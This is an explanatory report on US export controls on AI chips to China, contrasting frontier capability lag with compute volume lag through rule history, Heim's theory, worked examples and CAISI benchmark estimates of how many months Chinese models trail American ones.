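# Frontier capability lag and compute volume lag under AI chip export controls

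## What the two lags are and what the export controls restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, their long-run aim is to limit the ability of companies headquartered in China to obtain the compute for developing and deploying frontier models. Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

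After four years of export controls, Chinese companies publish models that score close to the best American ones on many tests. An analysis carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) concluded that China's AI ecosystem was still competitive with that of the United States. Yet Chinese companies complain of a shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. One possible explanation for such good models despite the shortage is that the shortage mainly affects something other than the quality of the best model.

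### Two ways of being behind

Frontier capability lag is the time between the leader's release of a model and the rival's first release of an equally capable one. If an American company releases a model in January that solves a certain set of programming tasks, and the first Chinese model to solve them appears in July, the lag on those tasks is six months.

Compute volume lag is the rival's shortfall in total usable computing power. Analysts give it as a ratio (for example, the leader has ten times as much) or as the number of years the rival needs to reach the leader's current total.

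Suppose a large restaurant puts a new dish on its menu, and four months later a smaller restaurant cooks one just as good. The smaller restaurant's frontier capability lag is four months. However, it has two ovens, while the larger one has twenty. Two ovens are enough to cook one excellent dish, but not to feed a full dining room or try forty recipes in a week in search of the next success. A critic can't tell how many ovens a restaurant has by tasting a single dish.

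The compute gap can be expressed as a ratio or in years, and the conversion depends on how fast the rival's stock grows. If the leader has *r* times the rival's compute, and the rival multiplies its own stock by *g* each year, the rival reaches the leader's present stock after log *r* / log *g* years. A tenfold gap is 2.1 years for a rival that triples its stock annually and 3.3 years for one that doubles it. The leader keeps buying chips in the meantime, so a rival "two years behind" in this sense will not catch up in two years.

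Frontier capability lag is measured between model release dates, so it does not account for stronger models that a developer may keep in-house for months. Compute volume lag covers only *usable* computing power, which excludes chips that sit in a warehouse for lack of electricity or working software.

### What the chips are for

AI developers use their chips in three ways, and each requires a different mix of arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and links between chips. Arithmetic speed is the number of calculations a chip performs per second, memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can read stored data, and the links carry data to and from other chips.

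The final training run is the single long computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips work on it together for weeks or months. At each step, every chip processes its own share of the data, works out how the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) should change, and exchanges its results with the others. Faster arithmetic shortens each step, while slow links between chips leave them idle waiting for data. The H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations would take about 29 days on 10,000 H100s and more than nine months on 1,000.

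Before committing to such a run, researchers test their ideas in many smaller ones, such as by changing the mix of data or the arrangement of the network. Experiment compute is the computing power spent on this work. Many of these trials need only tens or hundreds of chips, and one trial rarely has to wait for another, so researchers can spread them over several sites and use older hardware. Total chip-hours matter more for this work than fast links across a giant cluster, since a laboratory with half the chips can try roughly half as many ideas in a month.

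Serving, or inference, means running a finished model to answer users or power agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps). A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's active parameters from memory. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can make about 48 passes per second through a model whose parameters fill 70 gigabytes, however fast its arithmetic is. Operators can partly get around this limit by answering many users in the same pass, until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Even so, a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory can be poor for training and good for serving.

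Training and serving are also less distinct than they used to be. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt problems, score the attempts and adjust the model towards those that scored well. Generating the attempts can take up much of the chip time, and it is essentially the same work as serving a model to users.

Analysts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing power. The usual conversion divides a chip's arithmetic speed by that of the H100. Nvidia's published figures for the chips that matter to the history of the controls are as follows.

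| Chip | Arithmetic speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Links (gigabytes per second) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 600 | 0.32 |
| A800 | 312 | 2.0 | 400 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 | 1 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 | 1 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 | 0.15 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 | 1 |

Counting in H100-equivalents understates what a stock of H20s can do in serving models. As the H20 row shows, an H20 has about a seventh of an H100's arithmetic throughput but reads memory faster.

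### The controls from 2022 to early 2026

BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. According to its update a year later, the rule covered advanced computing chips, semiconductor manufacturing equipment, and chips bound for supercomputers. A chip needed a licence if it reached both a threshold for arithmetic performance and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for its links to other chips, as the A100 and H100 did. Because the rule covered only chips with fast links, it mainly affected the final training run.

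Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which kept the full arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but reduced link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. The slower links hardly affected experiments and serving, and had little effect even on training. BIS itself credited the substitutes with "nearly comparable AI model training capability," as quoted by The Republic of Agora. In *Where the Chips Fall*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes this outcome to two errors by BIS. BIS overestimated how much a limit on link speed would constrain developers, since manufacturers could understate the speed or sell chips with adjustable speeds. It also underestimated how far a developer could get with large quantities of weaker chips, which is inefficient but workable.

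Companies could also get around the controls by renting chips. In *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, CSIS describes how the Chinese company iFlyTek accessed A100s through cloud services without importing any chips.

In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's arithmetic speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 this gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Chips at or above 4,800 now needed a licence regardless of link speed, and a second test, based on performance per unit of chip area, extended the requirement to some smaller chips. The A800 and H800 both now needed a licence. BIS also extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies buying chips for their sites in other countries. It did less to restrict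 rented chips. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *all in*, described the package as "inching toward regulating chips-as-a-service."

This update restricted compute for the final training run and experiments much more than for serving, because Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new thresholds. BIS had limited arithmetic performance but not memory bandwidth, so Nvidia gave the H20 85% less arithmetic performance than the H100 but faster memory. In December 2024, BIS also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory itself, which Chinese chip designers need for their own serving and training chips.

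The Biden administration's last large step came in January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the diffusion rule, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added a control on the parameters of certain advanced closed models. Most countries would have received a fixed allocation of computing power. According to BIS's questions and answers on advanced compute resources, chips approved through an ordinary licence counted against the host country's total. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, cites an exception for smaller orders of up to 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Of all the steps so far, this one dealt most directly with volume, because it would have capped the total stock of chips in third countries and therefore every use a Chinese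 tenant could make of them. The rule never came into operation, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. These decisions mainly affected serving and the parts of reinforcement learning that resemble it, since an H20 adds little to a large training run.

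President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS published the legal text on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but it now reviews them case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It also limits the volume of a product going to China to half of what American customers receive. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic and exceeds it in memory, so the change made all three uses easier. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, objects that the policy gives Chinese developers high-end chips they would not otherwise have, and that it is ambiguous and hard to enforce.

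### The interim final rule of November 2026

All of these measures covered chips that cross a border, but not remote access, which means renting the use of chips over a network. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), attributes this to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS said that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully import H100s and rent them to a company in Beijing that could not lawfully buy them.

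BIS made its new rule public on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule is "interim final", which means that it is binding while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the BIS press release (BIS, 2026).

The central provision applies to data centres anywhere in the world. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to or for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. Compute is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s) at one data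 centre or across several "linked" ones.

On the assumptions used earlier, 760 H100s would need a little over a year for a training run of 10^25 operations. Outside estimates put the training run for GPT-4, a model from 2023, at about twice that size. No developer could keep up with the frontier on an allotment just under the threshold, but it could run a respectable programme of small experiments or serve a modest number of users.

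The control still applies after a chip's first sale. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later turns them over to a Chinese tenant above the threshold, the change of use needs a licence. Chips built into a foreign-made server are also covered, because the usual allowance for small shares of American content does not apply. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions". The control exempts commercial recommendation systems, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes as those of online shops and social media companies.

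Under a separate provision, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that the chips will be sent on elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt from this requirement as long as the exporter files reports (monthly, according to Stan). The exemption applies only to the five-country licence. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without that licence, but the worldwide control still applies if the supplier knows that the site will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies.

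The rule also gives foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an advanced chip made for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. This affects Chinese designers who have their chips made abroad. The rule also formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model parameters.

The rule's stated aim is to hinder companies from countries of concern in using American chips "to train advanced SI models", according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) That aim concerns frontier capability, but the legal test is an amount of compute, so the rule restricts volume. Apart from the exemption for recommendation systems, it makes no difference whether the tenant trains a model, runs experiments or serves customers.

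### What the rule leaves open

It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each tenant of a data centre or to all of them together. Morrison Foerster refers to compute provided to "companies", while Wiley Rein refers to compute provided to "an entity". If the limit applies to each tenant, one building could house several Chinese companies with 700 H100s each. The treatment of linked data centres matters just as much. Data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company that serves users from ten rented sites would normally balance its workload among them, which might well make them linked. Ten sites running unrelated experiments have less need to be connected, so experiments look like the easiest of the three uses of chips to divide into pieces below the threshold.

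The worldwide control is also weak because it depends on what the supplier knows about the eventual tenant, and a tenant can hide behind intermediaries. BIS expects data centres, foundries and exporters to check whether companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own their customers, a duty that EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) also reports. Stan adds that governments which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence rules. These measures do not recover chips that smugglers have already delivered. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical capacity. Lawyers also expect a dispute over the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese tenants, and Morrison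 Foerster calls these assertions "contestable".

The remaining gap may lie inside the United States, where a Chinese company might use the newest chips by building its own data centre or renting space in an American one. The worldwide control applies to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and the export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country. A sale from an American supplier to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. BIS likewise described the target of the rule as arrangements involving data centres "in third countries", and Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the agency's old position on remote access without overturning it. On this reading, neither a Chinese-owned data centre on American soil nor an American one with Chinese tenants needs a licence under the new provisions, although separate rules on weapons and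 military-intelligence uses would still apply. This reading is inferred from the acts that trigger the licence requirement rather than taken from a published BIS ruling.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, and not only the shipment of the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology expects it to bring some foreign use of compute hosted in the United States under export controls. In early December, Nanos and colleagues listed the bill as pending legislation. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

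## Theory: why a chip shortage should reduce volume before it weakens the best model

Whether the November 2026 rule, or any other limit on compute, can hold back a country's best model depends on how much of the country's compute that model uses. Lennart Heim, a compute researcher at RAND, an American research organisation, addressed this question in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (April 2025), three months after DeepSeek startled investors with R1, a model close to OpenAI's best on some tests. He expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, and argued that this would not prove that the controls had failed.

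### Heim's argument

The argument starts from the small share of compute that goes into final training runs. Heim describes this share only as "a fraction", but *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers' spending on final runs with their total spending on compute for research and development. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. It was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose totals came from their stock-market filings. The rest went into experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

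Developers also use chips for purposes other than research, and each developer uses only part of the industry's supply. Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI still used a tenth of its research compute for final runs, those runs together took less than 1.5% of the world's supply.

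A country with a tenth of the leader's chips can therefore still do a training run as large as the leader's if it gives that run priority. Heim compares such a country to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make a flagship product but pays more for each unit.

Heim expects the shortage to result in fewer companies at the frontier, fewer models in training at once and less deployment. A few months earlier, in an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, he had described how these losses reinforce one another. A developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and so makes fewer discoveries. If it can serve one million users instead of ten million, it also collects less data and earns less money, and then buys fewer chips for its next model. Heim conceded that state subsidies can break part of this cycle because they pay for projects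 that bring no immediate return.

### A worked example

Suppose the leader has 1,000 units of compute in one year and the rival has 100. Heim gives this roughly tenfold ratio in his text, although his chart, which puts 77% of compute in the United States and 12% in China, implies about six to one. Each side trains one model, and both training runs are the same size.

| Size of the run | Left to the leader | Left to the rival | Ratio of what is left |
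|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 80 | 12 to 1 |
| 90 | 910 | 10 | 91 to 1 |
| 110 | 890 | The rival cannot finish the run | None |

With a run of 20 units, the two models are equally good, and the ratio of the remaining compute is close to the ratio of the totals. With a run of 90 units, the models are still equally good, but the rival has 10 units left for all the experiments, other developers and users in the country. In general, if the leader has *L* units, the rival has *R* and the run takes *T*, the ratio of the remaining compute is (*L* − *T*) / (*R* − *T*), which rises without limit as *T* approaches *R*.

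Once *T* exceeds *R*, the volume lag becomes a frontier capability lag. The delay is short when *T* is only slightly larger than *R*. A rival with 100 units a year can finish a 110-unit run about five weeks after the end of the year if it stops all other work. A 200-unit run takes it two years, by which time the leader will probably have trained something larger. The leader also influences the lag, because it chooses the size of the frontier run. Increasing the run from 90 units to 110 takes another 2% of the leader's compute and prevents the rival from matching the model that year.

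The simple comparison of *T* with *R* assumes that the rival can use all its chips as well as the leader uses its own, and that both need the same amount of compute for the same model. A fuller condition for keeping up is

*T* / *c* ≤ *s* × *k* × *R*

Here *s* is the share of its compute that the rival can gather for one run, *k* is the fraction of nominal speed that the rival's chips deliver once linked, relative to the leader's chips, and *c* is how many times less compute a follower needs than the pioneer did. If *s* and *k* are both one half, the rival's 100 units count as 25, so a 30-unit run is too large unless the rival has found a way to do it with less compute.

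### Why the controls may bite harder later

Heim warned in the same commentary that the controls might have more effect as training runs grew. Developers used two chips in 2012 and clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said training runs at the time used about 20,000 chips, which a Chinese developer could still find, and he expected the gap to widen if future runs required millions.

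CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a similar limit. CSIS judges that China can match clusters of 100,000 chips, and possibly of 300,000 to 500,000, by combining smuggled chips, weakened Nvidia chips and domestically produced ones. It expects this approach to fail once a single frontier model needs millions of chips, perhaps by 2030.

If the size of the frontier run, *T*, grows by a factor of *a* each year and the rival's stock, *R*, by a factor of *b*, the rival reaches the threshold, where *T* overtakes *R*, after log(*R*/*T*) / log(*a*/*b*) years. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, though there is little data on closed models since early 2025. At fourfold growth, a rival that starts with 100 units when the frontier run takes 20 crosses the threshold after 2.3 years if it doubles its stock annually, and after 5.6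 years if it triples it. If the rival also quadruples its stock each year, it never crosses the threshold.

But fourfold growth cannot last forever. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute grows a third faster than the world's, they will hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Until then, frontier developers can use a larger share of national compute for each training run, and as they do, Heim's premise that a run takes a small share becomes less likely to hold.

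### The access effect and the performance effect

The example treats the compute needed for a given ability as fixed, but cheaper chips and better methods keep reducing it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model performance as *A*(*H*(*i*)), where *H*(*i*) is the number of operations that *i* dollars buys and *A*(*b*) is the performance that a training run of *b* operations yields. Both functions rise over time, *H* because a dollar buys more operations and *A* because methods improve. Together, these changes cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

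Such gains let more developers reach a given performance each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same gains also raise the performance that any given budget buys, including the largest (the performance effect). In their illustration, three developers with very different budgets pursue "Capability X". The largest reaches it after one round of improvements, a mid-sized company after two and an individual after three. By then the largest developer is far beyond it, and the order of the developers is unchanged.

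The model can give a rough length for the frontier capability lag if we add the rate at which training methods improve. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Heim, estimates that better methods have halved the required compute every eight months. If a rival keeps its training budget fixed and learns of every improvement immediately, it matches a run *n* times as large as its own after 8 × log₂ *n* months. That is 8 months for a run twice the size and about 27 months for one ten times the size. Since *n* is the ratio between two training runs, not between two countries' total compute, a country with a tenth of the compute can keep *n* close to 1 by concentrating what it has.

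Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions, which lengthens the lag in some cases and shortens it in others. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, which lengthens the lag. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million in 2023. The lag shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs for recognising handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leader has almost nothing left to gain and everyone else catches up. Even near a ceiling, a developer with more chips can run more copies of its model, or faster ones, for instance to defend computer networks.

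The capability lag can also disappear if a developer publishes its model's parameters or a spy steals them. Heim observed in the interview that training may take tens of thousands of chips but produces a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. Whoever obtains the file has a model as good as the leader's, but still needs chips to run it for many users.

### Gathering the chips for one run

Heim's argument depends on a country pooling enough of its compute, which is the factor *s* above. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese laboratory can match an American one, and it expects the Chinese government to centralise chips for that purpose. American compute is divided among several companies, so a rival that pooled all of its own would be competing with one company rather than the whole country. If the leader's largest laboratory held 130 of the leader's 1,000 units,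 a rival with all 100 of its units in one laboratory would nearly match it.

In mid-2025 Chinese developers were far from that position. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, calculated that China's domestic chips could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year, a thousand times the 10^25 needed for the training run described earlier. They still thought the supply too small for leading models, because dozens of developers shared it, a substantial part went to serving models to users, and large clusters of Huawei chips had a poor record of keeping their chips in use. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

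Beijing could order companies to share chips, but that would not make all the chips work together. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) notes that Chinese makers use different software, communication systems and number formats, and finds little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several makers' chips. Distance between data centres is another obstacle. CSIS mentions reports that Chinese developers already train models across separate data centres, but thinks this would require breakthroughs in letting each site update the model without waiting for the others.

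Cunningham notes that the smaller makers' chips can run experiments and serve users. A country can partly avoid these problems by using them that way and keeping its large uniform clusters for the main training run. Some developers are also building on a much larger scale. Tom's Hardware describes a one-gigawatt data centre for Z.ai that uses only Chinese chips, but warns that China can put up the building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

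### Linking weaker chips

Heim estimated that a developer might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chips at the time, to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The ratio follows from arithmetic speed, since a 910C performs about 750 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a B200 about 2,250 trillion. Heim added that the larger cluster would use more energy and that dividing the work among so many chips would be harder.

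Three to one now looks too favourable to Huawei. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a successor to the B200, has about five times the raw arithmetic performance of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT. Its delivered training performance is eight to ten times higher, because large Huawei clusters lose more time to communication and failures. On these estimates *k* is between 0.5 and 0.6, and replacing 100,000 GB300s would take 800,000 to a million Ascends. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The Hudson Institute puts Nvidia's current advantage per chip at five to eight times and thinks it could reach 17 times by 2027.

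For runs below the very largest, however, weak chips have proved adequate. The Chinese delivery company Meituan trained its model LongCat-2.0 from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, reports that the run covered more than 35 trillion tokens without a rollback to an earlier state. The model uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run took about 10^25 operations. Cunningham estimates that it lasted 33 days and considers Meituan's account technically feasible. LongCat-2.0 is competent but ranks below the leading models.

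Cunningham also estimates that training a stronger Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, assuming Moonshot used as much data as Meituan. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete such a run in about 49 days, or from 33 to 146 days depending on how much time it lost to faults. The same number of GB300s would need about five days. A run of this size would therefore take weeks or months longer on the inferior chips. Even so, DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

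The largest Huawei site that Epoch AI has described is much smaller than the world's largest AI data centre, but it could still support a large training run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts this at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Horinger has 18% as much power, going by the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives for Colossus 2, so it needs about two and a half times as much electricity per unit of compute. If Huawei gave the entire site to one run and achieved 30% of the chips' nominal speed, it could perform 10^26 operations, ten times the estimate for LongCat-2.0, in about seven weeks.

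### Copying the leader's methods

A follower gains most if it can skip the experiments the pioneer ran to find out what works. According to Denain and Wu's figures, the final training run accounts for 9.6% of research compute at OpenAI. At that ratio, a programme with a final run of 20 units takes 208 units in total. It takes 163 at Z.ai's ratio and 88 at MiniMax's. A rival with 100 units could complete the programme only at MiniMax's ratio, although the final run alone would take just a fifth of its stock.

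MiniMax's ratio is higher, as one would expect of a company that learns from others and experiments less. The evidence is thin, though. Z.ai is also a follower, but its ratio is close to OpenAI's. Excluding video model training lowers MiniMax's ratio to about 12%, although Denain and Wu regard that figure as a lower bound.

Followers copy quickly when they can. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several developers matched the approach of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1.

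Copying has become harder since the leading American companies stopped publishing their designs, around the time of GPT-4. Heim told ChinaTalk that methods still leak, for example at parties in San Francisco. In the same conversation, the historian Chris Miller asked whether methods can be followed like recipes or depend on skills that nobody writes down. Heim thought unwritten skill mattered a great deal in chipmaking and perhaps less in AI, a much younger field.

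In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A follower that understands a new method the day it is released still needs perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. Leaders also copy followers, most easily when the followers publish their models, and gains that both sides share don't narrow the gap. Epoch AI expects more from distillation, which may narrow the gap severalfold because it helps the follower more than the leader.

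The simple threshold does not account for this. If discoveries come from experiments, a rival that has enough compute for the final run may still make its discoveries later, or wait for others to make them. A volume lag would then lengthen the capability lag well before *T* reached *R*.

### The objection that developers adapt

Another criticism is that chips are not a dependable chokepoint. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a think tank comment, argues that developers will get around any single point of control. Smugglers supply some of the missing chips, and developers make up for others with more efficient algorithms, better memory management and synthetic data, as DeepSeek did. Chatham House adds that the contest is increasingly about who brings AI into wide use first, and that small models built without the best chips can be valuable for that.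 *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that the restrictions may also have made open models, which users can run and modify locally, more attractive.

Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, and its main example, DeepSeek's success with a single model, is also what one would expect from Heim's argument. The two sides disagree about whether scarcity makes developers more inventive. In a RAND commentary, Lin and Heim reply that scarcity also limits how many experiments developers can run. They argue that if it were an advantage on balance, start-ups with little compute would lead the field instead of the companies that had invested heavily in AI chips. They add that DeepSeek was a poor test of scarcity, since it had bought 10,000 A100s before the controls began and trained its V3 model on H800s, which the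 first rule did not cover.

Substitutes for American chips are also expensive to make. The Asia Society cites estimates that the most advanced process at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC costs 40% to 50% more than the equivalent at its Taiwanese competitor TSMC, and that SMIC's yield of working chips is about a third of TSMC's.

Adaptation therefore helps the rival's best model much more than its volume. In the worked example, the rival can complete the 110-unit run with its 100 units if its training methods are 1.1 times as efficient as the leader's. To get as much use out of its whole stock as the leader gets out of its own, it would have to be ten times as efficient in training, experiments and serving, and keep the leader from learning its methods.

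## Benchmark tests: how many months the best Chinese models are behind

Benchmark tests give the most direct measure of frontier capability lag. A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of tasks, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers or repairing faults in real software. Most estimates from 2026 place the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Estimates for some individual models vary more. DeepSeek's own figures for one of its models imply a lag of two months, while government testers put the same model eight months behind. Estimates differ mainly because analysts choose different tests and use different rules to turn scores into dates.

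### How a score becomes a lag

To convert benchmark scores into a lag in months, analysts place American and Chinese models on one scale of ability. They then find how long ago the best American model was at the new Chinese model's level.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, builds its scale with item response theory. Psychologists developed this method for exams in which students answer questions of unequal difficulty. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

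*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimates both θ and δ by searching for the values that best reproduce the models' results on the tasks.

The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). Each model gets a single number for ability, so a model that excels at mathematics but struggles with software gets an average that depends on the mix of tasks. CAISI gives equal weight to each subject area, and to each benchmark within an area.

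CAISI then converts θ to a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task. It plots each model's rating against its release date and uses least squares to fit one straight line to the American frontier models and another to the Chinese ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines a frontier model as one with a higher rating than every earlier model from the same country. The lines start with OpenAI's o1 because models from then on could reason at length before answering.

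The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines. If both rise by *b* points a month and the American line is *D* points higher, the lag is *D* / *b* months. If one line is steeper, the lag changes over time. Each slope is based on only a few models, so CAISI also draws a band around each line and rejects with 95% confidence any trend that leaves the band at any point.

### The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

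DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, a day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subject areas and compared it with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller OpenAI model. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, except for the overall rating.

| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from a sample of tasks) |
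| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (unpublished) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| All | Overall rating | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

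GPT-5.5 is rated 460 points above V4 Pro. Under the fitted model, its odds of solving any given task are therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, and about 60% of tasks that V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

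CAISI found that V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI's trend lines for American and Chinese models are also roughly eight months apart. If GPT-5 had about the same rating as V4 Pro, the American frontier gained about 460 points between August 2025 and April 2026, or about 54 a month. At that pace, an error of 50 points in V4 Pro's rating would change the estimated lag by about a month.

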